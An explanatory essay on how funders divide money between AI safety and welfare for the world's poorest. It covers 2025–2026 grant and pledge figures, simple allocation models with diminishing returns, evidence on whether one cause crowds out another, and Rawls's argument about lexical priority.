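# Dividing resources between AI safety and welfare benefits for the worst-off

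## What is being divided, and what does a trade-off between the two goals mean?

A foundation with $100 million to give away can split it between research into the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and health programmes in poor countries, but each dollar can go to only one of them. Economists, philosophers and grantmakers have proposed rules for splitting such a budget, ranging from everything for one goal to a fixed share for each. The rules differ mostly in how they compare a fairly certain, near-term benefit for very poor people with a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe for everybody.

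Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, faces this choice every year. It mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In August 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $212 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, added $64 million. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the nets will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. At that rate, $100 million would avert about 24,000 deaths, most of them among children under five.

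At about the same time, the same funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. So $100 million, slightly less than the base, buys researchers' salaries, a great deal of computing, and a small pot for grants to others. Resolution gives no estimate of lives saved. Its stated aim is to make faster progress on alignment or, failing that, to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

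AI safety spending is largely meant to reduce existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Researchers can't count averted extinctions the way they count malaria deaths, so estimates come from models and expert opinion. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

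### What counts on each side

AI safety spending is money and labour put into technical research, testing, security or governance to lower the chance that AI causes catastrophe. The Resolution grant is a clear case. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports smaller grants of $500,000 for tests of whether AI models will manipulate their users and $100,000 for a British think tank to run polling and press work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. The think-tank grant funds no technical research, but it counts as safety spending because of its purpose.

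Broad welfare benefits are gains, such as health care, cash or services, that reach many people soon, above all the worst-off. Examples include bed nets and a programme to add iron to wheat flour in India, which is expected to reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The worst-off are the people with the lowest well-being or fewest resources in the group considered. For a funder who can give anywhere, that group is everyone now alive. A child in the DRC, where about one in 12 children dies before the age of five, is near the bottom on most measures.

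Some spending is harder to place. Biosecurity, the prevention of engineered pandemics, is the largest such case. AI could make biological weapons easier to build, as Coefficient Giving argued when it sought proposals in the field, yet a stockpile of masks protects people from a pandemic whoever designed the virus. Funders draw the line in different places:

- Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity separately from AI safety.
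- The OpenAI Foundation puts it under "AI resilience", together with cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.
- EA Funds will support it, for now, only where it overlaps with AI.

AI tools for health raise a similar problem. The bulletin lists "AI healthcare tech" among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who pays for one of the larger safety funds. A diagnostic app is a welfare benefit if classified by its purpose, even when a safety funder pays for it.

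Income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI is also a welfare benefit, but it may miss the worst-off. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which it said might make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic named labour-market effects as one area of focus. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* cites research by the International Monetary Fund that AI will affect about 40% of jobs, and up to 60% in advanced economies. Support for workers in those jobs would therefore go disproportionately to people in rich countries.

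### Who divides the money, and what each gives up

A philanthropist who funds AI safety gives up other grants, now or later. But staff time can be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, describes millions going unspent for another year when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker. In that situation, the money not spent on safety does not buy mosquito nets instead.

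Governments pay by cutting other public services or by raising taxes, which reduces their citizens' private consumption. Jones models the loss of consumption with a society that has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*, so that *c* + *x* = *y*. To find the right *x*, he uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in its members' risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person.

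The American figure measures willingness to pay to avert a death, not the cost of averting one. It implies that $100 million is worth spending to avert ten deaths, though the same sum averts thousands in the DRC.

Jones leaves open who would do the spending. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, treats spending by each national government on behalf of its own citizens as a natural extension of his model. The alternative to safety spending is then consumption by an average citizen, and the calculation excludes poor children in other countries.

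To do more safety research, an AI company mostly gives up computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing among work on stronger models (50%), safety research (5%) and paying customers (45%). These starting shares are assumed, not measured. Extra computing for safety research must be taken from one of the other two uses, neither of which is aid to the worst-off. A company chooses between safety and welfare mainly when it gives its wealth away, as Anthropic proposes to do. Gan adds that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety work can also make models stronger, so any safety share that a company reports is a rough figure.

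### Opportunity cost, marginal value and diminishing returns

Opportunity cost is the value of the best use that a funder turns down. If nets are the best alternative, the opportunity cost of a $100 million alignment grant is the deaths those nets would have averted. The figure of 24,000 probably overestimates those deaths, because it is an average over the whole $276 million. The decision depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money. GiveWell explains that the grant expanded to provinces where it expects less benefit per dollar, closer to the minimum it will accept. Another $100 million would presumably start at that lower level of benefit.

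Funders usually choose the best projects first, so each further dollar tends to do less good than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns too. In his baseline, halving the computing power for work on stronger models slows progress to about 71% of its original pace, so the second half of the computing power had been adding only about 29%.

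Funders track diminishing returns with a "bar", the lowest value per dollar they will accept. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times as it came to expect more money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may allow about $90 million in grants it would otherwise have refused. Coefficient Giving cut its bar for health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or a grant must save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, compared with every $50 under the old bar.

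If the last dollar achieves more in one programme than in another, a funder should move money to the first until the last dollar achieves the same in both. Coefficient Giving gives this as its main reason for sending more of its money through GiveWell. By its own conversion, its funding bar of 1,000x equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's bar is 6 times that benchmark, so the last dollar does more good at GiveWell. It also thinks that GiveWell's returns fall more slowly as money comes in, so lowering the bar by a given amount makes room for more spending there.

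All of this is within health and wellbeing, where a year of healthy life can serve as a common unit. To apply the rule across both goals, a funder has to decide how many years of healthy life a small cut in the chance of catastrophe is worth.

### A model with two goals

The simplest model takes that judgement as given and writes it as a weight. Let *s* be safety spending and *b* spending on broad welfare benefits, in millions of dollars, with *s* + *b* = 100. The funder picks the split that maximises

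*w* · ln(*s*) + (1 − *w*) · ln(*b*)

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on safety, and ln is the natural logarithm, a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly. The next million adds about *w*/*s* if it goes to safety and (1 − *w*)/*b* if it goes to welfare. At the best split the two are equal:

*w*/*s* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *s*), and so *s* = 100*w*.

Safety's share of the budget equals its weight, *w*, so the money splits 50/50 when *w* = 0.5 and 90/10 when *w* = 0.9. At the 90/10 split, the next million adds 0.9/90 = 0.01 if it goes to safety and 0.1/10 = 0.01 if it goes to benefits.

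The result is tidy partly because of the logarithm, not because of anything about AI or malaria. Neither goal can end up with nothing (unless its weight is zero), because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as spending on a goal approaches zero. The best split also doesn't depend on how effective the grants are, which few grantmakers would accept as advice. Suppose the funder learns that safety grants work ten times better than she had thought. The first term becomes *w* · ln(10*s*), which equals *w* · ln(10) + *w* · ln(*s*). Since *w* · ln(10) is a constant, the best split stays the same.

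With constant returns, the funder now maximises *w* · *s* + (1 − *w*) · *b*, so every million for safety adds *w*, regardless of how much safety has already received. At *w* = 0.51 safety gets all $100 million, and at *w* = 0.49 it gets nothing. Economists call an all-or-nothing split like this a corner solution.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. Let the value of the next million fall in proportion to 1/*s*^*r* for safety and 1/*b*^*r* for welfare, where *r* sets how fast returns diminish. The best split then satisfies *s*/*b* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^(1/*r*), with these results (safety first, in millions of dollars):

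| How fast returns diminish | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 (constant returns) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 69 / 31 | 99 / 1 |
| *r* = 1 (the logarithm) | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 |
| *r* = 2 | 55 / 45 | 75 / 25 |

Two funders who both put a weight of 0.9 on safety can differ by $24 million only because they use differently shaped curves.

The best split also depends on the funder's size. Someone with $3,000 to give cannot noticeably change the returns in either field, so under the model she should give everything to the better cause. A foundation with a billion dollars is large enough that its own giving changes those returns.

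The best way for a funder to divide her money also depends on what others spend. Suppose that other funders already spend $300 million on health and nothing on safety. If our funder weighs the goals equally under the logarithmic model, the ideal division of the combined $400 million is $200 million for each. She gets closest to this by giving her whole $100 million to safety, even though she gives both goals equal weight.

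### Three senses of crowding out

Crowding out means that one goal gains money, attention or moral weight at another's expense. People who object that AI safety crowds out help for those in need today may mean any of the three.

Moral weight is how a funder ranks the goals before spending anything. Under lexical priority, a lower goal counts only once the higher goal is fully met or does not apply. If safety ranks higher, health programmes get nothing while safety work can still use the money. This differs in kind from giving safety a heavy weight. In the logarithmic model, health still gets $10 million at *w* = 0.9 and $1 million at *w* = 0.99. No survey or budget figure could show whether lexical priority is right.

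In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday warnings about AI draw people's attention away from its present harms. They found no such effect in their experiments, where participants still put bias, misinformation and job losses first. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes gave the sample as 10,800 people. In the University of Zurich's account, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments compared only harms from AI, so they leave open whether talk of extinction draws attention away from malaria or poverty.

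When one funder moves money from nets to AI alignment, the effect on the worst-off can also depend on how other funders react. GiveWell (2024) first estimates that a $3,000 donation for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria protects 498 children for a season and averts 1.3 deaths. It then lowers the number of deaths averted to 1.0, because it expects other funders to respond by shifting some of their own money to other programmes. GiveWell makes a similar correction for the DRC grant, which pays for about 92 million nets, because it thinks half of them would have reached people anyway. Likewise, if one foundation leaves health for AI safety, others may fill part of the gap, in which case the worst-off lose less than the sum that moved.

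## How much money goes to each goal, and has one displaced the other?

Philanthropists expect to commit about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Rich countries' governments spend about a hundred times as much on foreign aid, even though they have been cutting it. The biggest sums in the news don't count toward either total yet, because they are shares in AI companies that the owners have promised to give away or have not yet sold.

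### What AI safety receives

The *AI safety funder bulletin* has a funder-by-funder tally of philanthropic money. Its compilers describe many of the numbers as best guesses. In millions of dollars, the main entries are:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 350 | growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
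| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | estimate based on its plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | middle of an announced range |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 | mixed |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 | |

The total includes some dollars twice, since a few of these funders give to one another. A third of the 2026 figure comes from the rough estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Without those two, giving would still more than double from 2025, mostly because of Coefficient Giving.

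Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 figure is lower than the bulletin's $400 million because it counts technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), while the bulletin's compilers added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds.

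These are commitments, which grantees may take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $58 million a year, but they add $138 million to the total when the funder commits the money. Actual spending on AI safety in 2026 is therefore probably well below $1.8 billion.

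Public budgets are harder to add up because safety work is funded through larger science, security and standards programmes. The budgets that are easiest to identify are small. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2024 the US Congress set aside $10 million for an American counterpart.

Spending inside AI companies could exceed both. Anthropic, for example, needs about $70.7 billion to cover its computing and infrastructure commitments over 12 months, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). If 1% of that went to safety research, it would be about $700 million, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. At the 5% that Gan assumed in his model, it would be about $3.5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows the true share, so any figure for global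 spending on AI safety probably leaves out a large part of the total.

### What people in extreme poverty receive

For a global funder, the worst-off are people in extreme poverty. Governments pay for most of the aid intended to help them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects donor countries' figures, reported about $212 billion in official development assistance for 2024.

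That number is higher than what the poorest receive because it includes cheap loans, aid to middle-income countries, and some of the cost of hosting refugees in donor countries. Even if only a tenth of it reached people in extreme poverty, they would still receive more than ten times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Aid is also falling. In mid-2025 the OECD projected a drop of 9% to 17% for that year, or $19 billion to $36 billion. The United States dismantled its main aid agency, USAID, and Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. AI safety did not get this money. If its philanthropic funders had given their entire 2026 budget to aid instead, they would have made up 5% to 9% of the projected drop.

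Private funders have replaced only a small part of what governments withdrew. GiveWell made 25 grants, worth about $53 million, in direct response to the American cuts (GiveWell 2026). Most of this money went to preventing and treating malaria. GiveWell looked for the most cost-effective gaps rather than trying to replace lost funding in general, so it funded some unusual things, including guarantees for programmes whose expected payments might not arrive.

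GiveWell's grants totalled $418 million in the year to January 2026, over 20% more than the year before. In February it planned to give $500 million or more in 2026. By July it had already committed over $400 million and expected the total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Much of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two organisations' health budgets together would count the same money twice.

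The Gates Foundation is much larger than either. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has compared a projected $40 billion a year in new philanthropy to four or five Gates Foundations, which implies that the foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year. Not all of that goes to the global poor, but the total is about five times the yearly budget of all AI safety philanthropy.

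AI safety funding is tiny compared with government aid. Within the small group of donors who follow GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, however, AI safety received more in 2025 than GiveWell granted to health and poverty programmes.

### Shares, pledges and grants

The AI companies' charitable vehicles are far bigger on paper than any of these budgets. Most of that wealth is equity, and very little of it has reached anybody:

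| Vehicle | Grants made | Planned giving | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about $41 million in 2025 | at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026; $25 billion with no end date | about $167 billion, including rights to more shares, at the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | none announced | no timetable at launch | 5% of the company, about $75 billion at the price of its stock-market debut |
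| Anthropic's seven co-founders | no total published | 80% of their equity, with no deadline | $112 billion at the same price |

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and received 26% of its shares when the company restructured in 2025. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the value of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 and its total grants for that year. The foundation gave away about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. If it gives $1 billion in the year from March 2026, that will be about $6 per $1,000 of those holdings.

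Almost all the 2025 grants went to local organisations in the United States. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups through its People-First AI Fund. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports a second round of $9.5 million and a commitment of another $50 million for 2026. Some of the groups presumably serve poor Americans, but few of those people would be among the worst-off worldwide.

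OpenAI said that the foundation "expects to invest" at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 across four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. This could include spending other than grants, although WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported the whole sum as grants. The larger $25 billion commitment, for curing diseases and AI resilience, has no time frame.

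The life-science programmes are the clearest so far. The first, launched in April, funds research on Alzheimer's disease. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced a second in *Public Data for Health*, with more than $125 million for scientific datasets, including data to help AI models predict how drugs spread through the body. Better drugs could eventually help very poor people too, but only after a treatment is developed and somebody makes it affordable, whereas bed nets work immediately.

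The foundation's earlier grants for safety were small. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation now puts safety under AI resilience, and its reported plans give no separate budget for making AI models safe, so the bulletin's $250 million figure is only a guess.

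Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, which might make payments to "specific populations", on 18 October 2026. Anthropic will own the fund outright and start it with 5% of its shares. The Straits Times reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above an undisclosed baseline. At the announcement, the plan still needed stockholders' approval and the company had set no eligibility rules, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. So nobody can yet say whether the payments would go to laid-off office workers in California or farmers in Malawi.

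The fund does not appear to pay for AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep its safety and interpretability research (understanding what happens inside AI models) within the company. Safety money will therefore come from Anthropic's operating budget and charitable money from the fund's shares, so spending more on one need not reduce the other, at least in the company's accounts.

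Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The initial public offering (IPO) valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the co-founders' 80% pledges are worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Each of the seven co-founders also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic describes them in its filing, as quoted by UNN, as "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent".

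Anthropic employees may also give a lot. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches donated equity, and some early hires received three shares for every one they gave. Anthropic says that these gifts, the fund and the co-founders' pledges will together commit about 20% of its shares to public purposes, which would be about $300 billion at the IPO price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027.

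It is also unclear who the recipients will be. International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reports Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that global health is becoming a focus for the company. Observer reports that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have already committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to screen vaccine candidates and to support health workers and farmers, particularly in lower-income countries. At least one Anthropic co-founder, however, planned to donate to a savings programme for American children.

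Berger's $40 billion a year is a projection of what these fortunes could add to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the figure comes from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe separately estimated at least $37 billion. The two estimates are close, but both depend on the value of the same few companies, so their agreement does little to confirm either one.

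Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes how to estimate the money that such fortunes will provide for health, by multiplying the value of the assets by the share that will go to philanthropy in the near term, and then by the share of that giving that will support health and wellbeing. If Anthropic's co-founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a fifth of that went to global health, it would receive about $1.1 billion a year. If the share price then halved and global health's portion fell to a tenth, it would receive $280 million a year. Both cases are easy to imagine, though neither is a forecast. The difference between them is about twice what GiveWell granted in all of 2025.

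### Did safety grants grow at the expense of health grants?

Coefficient Giving is the best place to look for displacement because it funds both goals on a large scale, mostly with the same donors' money. If AI safety were taking money from health, Coefficient Giving's total health grants should have shrunk, or grown less than they otherwise would have.

Funding for global health has not shrunk. Global health received the largest share of what Tuna and Moskovitz had given away by late 2025, according to Forbes India. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. That $825 million increase exceeds the growth in its AI safety commitments from 2025 to 2026, which will be about $650 million if those commitments total $1 billion for 2026. The funder's largest grant, for the malaria nets in the DRC, came in the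 same month as its $352 million for AI.

The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says that Coefficient Giving's total rose by over 50% to more than $1 billion, so it grew by at least $333 million. AI safety accounts for $183 million of that growth, and biosecurity accounts for another $35 million, having risen from $30 million to $65 million. That leaves at least $115 million of growth for everything else, including health, farm animal welfare and scientific research.

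Other causes seem to have gained as well, but donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) could have supplied most of the $115 million. Berger says that money from these donors more than doubled, to over $200 million, so they added at least $100 million. Some of their money went to a fund against lead poisoning, which mostly helps people in poorer countries, and some to a fund for "abundance and growth". The published totals don't show whether Good Ventures itself gave more to the global poor in 2025 than in 2024.

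Coefficient Giving's planned funding for GiveWell's recommendations also dropped earlier, from $350 million in 2022 to $300 million for the following three years combined. Its AI work grew over part of that period, but the drop could also be explained by the fall in the value of its donors' assets and its higher bar for health grants. The timing alone can't show how much each contributed. Still, taken alone, those years give more reason to suspect displacement than 2026 does.

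AI safety can displace health funding even when both budgets rise, because health might have received more if the funder had never taken up AI safety. If Coefficient Giving had held its AI commitments at the 2024 level, it would have had over $800 million more in 2026 for other things. It might have given that money to GiveWell, saved it, or spent it on farm animals.

The funder says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing its AI and biosecurity team from doing more, so a further dollar for health this year would not force that team to give up a grant. However, money left over in 2026 can go to either goal in 2027.

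Coefficient Giving also expects powerful AI, if the world handles it safely, to make the world much richer and so reduce the need for health aid later. It gives this as a secondary reason to "spend down a fixed pot" of health and wellbeing money faster. The funder's views about AI therefore raised its health spending in 2026. But if the pot is fixed, spending more now leaves less for later, and Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a "one-off surge".

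If health grants fall back in 2027 while AI grants keep rising, that would be weak evidence of displacement, because Coefficient Giving announced that the surge in health grants was temporary before it knew what its AI team would need. The evidence would be better if Coefficient Giving refused health grants that it would have accepted in 2026 and gave the needs of AI safety as the reason. In that case, the worst-off would clearly be losing money to AI safety.

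### The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms

The best-known complaint about crowding out is about attention more than grants. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, replied publicly that it was dangerous to let a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distract people from what companies were already doing.

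They listed the harms they meant: worker exploitation and data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They argued that talk of superhuman machines also hides who is responsible, because it treats AI as an agent and draws attention away from the firms that build and sell it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices. That June, an editorial in *Nature* made the related argument that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and gets in the way of regulating the harms AI causes now.

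The critics make at least two claims. The psychological claim is that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or exploitation. The political claim is that companies, legislators and journalists who discuss extinction do less about present harms, whatever the public thinks.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the psychological claim in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then said how worried they were about various effects of AI.

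People who read the headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Because the headlines were evidently strong enough to change minds, the lack of any drop in concern about immediate harms is more informative than a plain null result. If attention to AI risks were a fixed quantity, the added concern about catastrophe should have reduced concern about these harms.

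However, participants could rate extinction and job losses as equally alarming without giving anything up, while a parliamentary committee with ten days of hearings has to choose how to divide its time. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines rather than to the years of coverage the critics complain about. The participants were members of the public, not the legislators and editors the political claim is about.

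A closer test of the political claim would measure how people divide a scarce resource, such as time or money. Researchers could compare how many hours legislators spent on AI and discrimination before and after a burst of extinction warnings, or give experienced officials a fixed budget and see how the warnings change their allocations. Hoes and Gilardi's results make the psychological claim unlikely, at least over short periods, but they barely change how likely the political claim is.

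The worst-off are also a different group in this dispute. The critics speak for people harmed by AI systems, such as poorly paid data labellers or applicants rejected by biased programs. Some of these people are very poor, but the group does not include children at risk of malaria.

### Do donors to one cause give less to others?

In their 2022 paper *Lift and Shift*, the economists Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm looked for displacement in actual donations. They compared what British donors gave before and after major disaster appeals, using Charities Aid Foundation accounts, which record gifts to many charities. A successful appeal could raise total giving, or it could only shift money between charities or from one month to another.

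They found that total donations rose after an appeal and that donors did not give less to other charities, although the timing of some of those gifts changed. A researcher who looked at only the first week or two could therefore mistake a gift that had moved by a month for one that was gained or lost.

Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx reached a similar answer with American tax data in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), which used deadly tornadoes as a natural experiment. In places more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, households gave over $1 million more for each person killed. Charities based in those places did not lose money as a result, and the estimates rule out a loss of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

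Both studies are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed sum for charity, so that any new cause must take its share from the old ones. They also give some reason to think that an ordinary household that starts giving to AI safety won't cut its gifts to malaria charities by the same amount. But disasters are vivid, brief and widely reported, while AI safety groups seek support year after year, often from people who already think carefully about which cause is best. Someone who has decided to give 10% of her income to the most effective charity she can find has a fixed total, so she will move money from one cause to another when she changes her mind.

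The largest donors' position is closer to hers than to that of the tornado donors. A household can pay for an extra gift by eating out less. Tuna and Moskovitz already intend to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, according to Forbes India. In late 2025, it estimated that Moskovitz himself held about $11 billion and Good Ventures another $10 billion. When they give $160 million to an alignment lab, their own consumption barely changes, so the money comes out of what they would otherwise have given to something else, now or later. Rising asset prices have let them increase both budgets at once. If those prices fall, they would have to decide which budget to cut first.

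## When does strict priority for one goal leave nothing for the rest?

A strict ranking leaves nothing for the lower goal when the higher goal can absorb the whole budget. This happens if more money always does the higher goal some good, however little. It can also happen if the higher goal can be fully met, but only for more money than the funder has. The philosopher John Rawls noticed the first problem while developing a theory of justice that ranks freedom above wealth. Whether that problem arises for AI safety depends largely on whether anyone can define "safe enough" precisely.

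### Rawls's alternative to weighing principles

People who care about justice usually care about several things, such as political freedom and help for the poor, and these can conflict. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls called the question of which should give way the "priority problem". Utilitarians have an easy answer because their only basic principle is to maximize total well-being. Those Rawls called intuitionists accept several principles and hold that no rule can fix their weights, so each person has to balance them by judgement.

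Rawls thought this left too much open. If two people weigh the same principles differently and neither can explain why, they cannot argue any further, so he called an intuitionist theory "but half a conception" of justice. Two funders who put weights of 0.6 and 0.9 on safety in the two-goal budget model are in the same position. Rawls accepted that nobody can avoid intuition entirely, but he wanted to rely on it less.

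He proposed putting some principles in a lexical order, named after the order of words in a dictionary. Every word that starts with "a" comes before every word that starts with "b", and the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, a lower principle is considered only when the higher ones are fully met or do not apply, so nobody has to choose weights.

In the final version of Rawls's theory, the order is:

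1. equal basic liberties, such as the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest
2. fair equality of opportunity
3. the difference principle, under which inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off members of the society
4. efficiency and the total sum of advantages.

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) argued that ranking basic liberties first means, for example, that a government may not take the vote away from a group because its members might block policies the economy needs. This holds even if the people who lose the vote are the ones who would get richer.

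Rawls conceded that strict priority "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He also saw that it works only if the higher principles have a limited application and "establish definite requirements which can be fulfilled". Otherwise, the lower ones will never come into play. He gave the utilitarian principle as an example of one that should not come first. Total well-being can always go up, so a society that ranked it first would never get to anything else. Equal liberty can come first because, he supposed, a society can achieve it.

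A goal is satiable if it can be fully met, after which no more spending on it is required. Rawls's passage contains this idea, though not the word. In 1971, his own first principle was not clearly satiable. It entitled everyone to the "most extensive total system" of equal liberties, which sounds like something a society could always have more of. In the 1981 lecture, he changed the wording to "a fully adequate scheme".

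Rawls did not give crowding out as his reason for the change. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had pointed out that "most extensive" gives a usable answer only in the simplest cases. Rawls also came to think that there was nothing sensible to maximise, since nobody wants a society to produce as many moral decisions as possible. Still, the change gave him a top-priority principle that could be fully satisfied, as his earlier warning required.

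Rawls wrote that lexical ordering in general "cannot be strictly correct", though it might be "an illuminating approximation" under special conditions. He also meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, and he explicitly left out the case of someone sharing goods among needy people she knows. A foundation's grants are closer to that case than to a constitution. So a funder can't cite his theory to justify any particular split of her money, but his warning about later principles is a point of logic that holds for any strict ranking.

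### The same warning on a $100 million budget

Neither of Rawls's works discusses AI. To apply his warning, suppose that a funder has $100 million and ranks AI safety above broad welfare benefits. She is trying to reduce the risk from one unlikely way AI could cause human extinction. Its probability is 10 in a billion, and every $60 million she spends on reducing it halves that probability. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

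If her top goal is to reduce the risk as far as possible, safety gets all $100 million. Halving the probability never brings it to zero, so each dollar still lowers it a little and the goal is never fully met. The probability ends at about 3.1 in a billion.

If her top goal is to bring the risk down to 5 in a billion, she reaches it after $60 million and has $40 million left for welfare. The ranking is just as strict as before. A third funder has no strict ranking at all, only a weight of 0.99 on safety and logarithmic returns:

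| Funder's rule | Safety ($ million) | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk as far as possible, then fund welfare | 100 | 0 |
| Bring the risk down to 5 in a billion, then fund welfare | 60 | 40 |
| Put a weight of 0.99 on safety, with logarithmic returns | 99 | 1 |

Strict priority leaves nothing for welfare when the goal that comes first is also open-ended. Neither condition is enough alone. Welfare does much better under strict priority for a satiable goal than under a heavy finite weight. The third funder never finishes with safety but doesn't give it strict priority, and still gives $1 million to welfare.

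The $40 million difference between the first two funders lowers the risk by a little under 2 in a billion, which averts about 15 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Spending the same money on nets would avert about 9,800 deaths, at GiveWell's average of $4,100 per death averted. Counting future generations could reverse the comparison, but the first funder has no reason to compare the two options, because under her ranking the result cannot change what she does.

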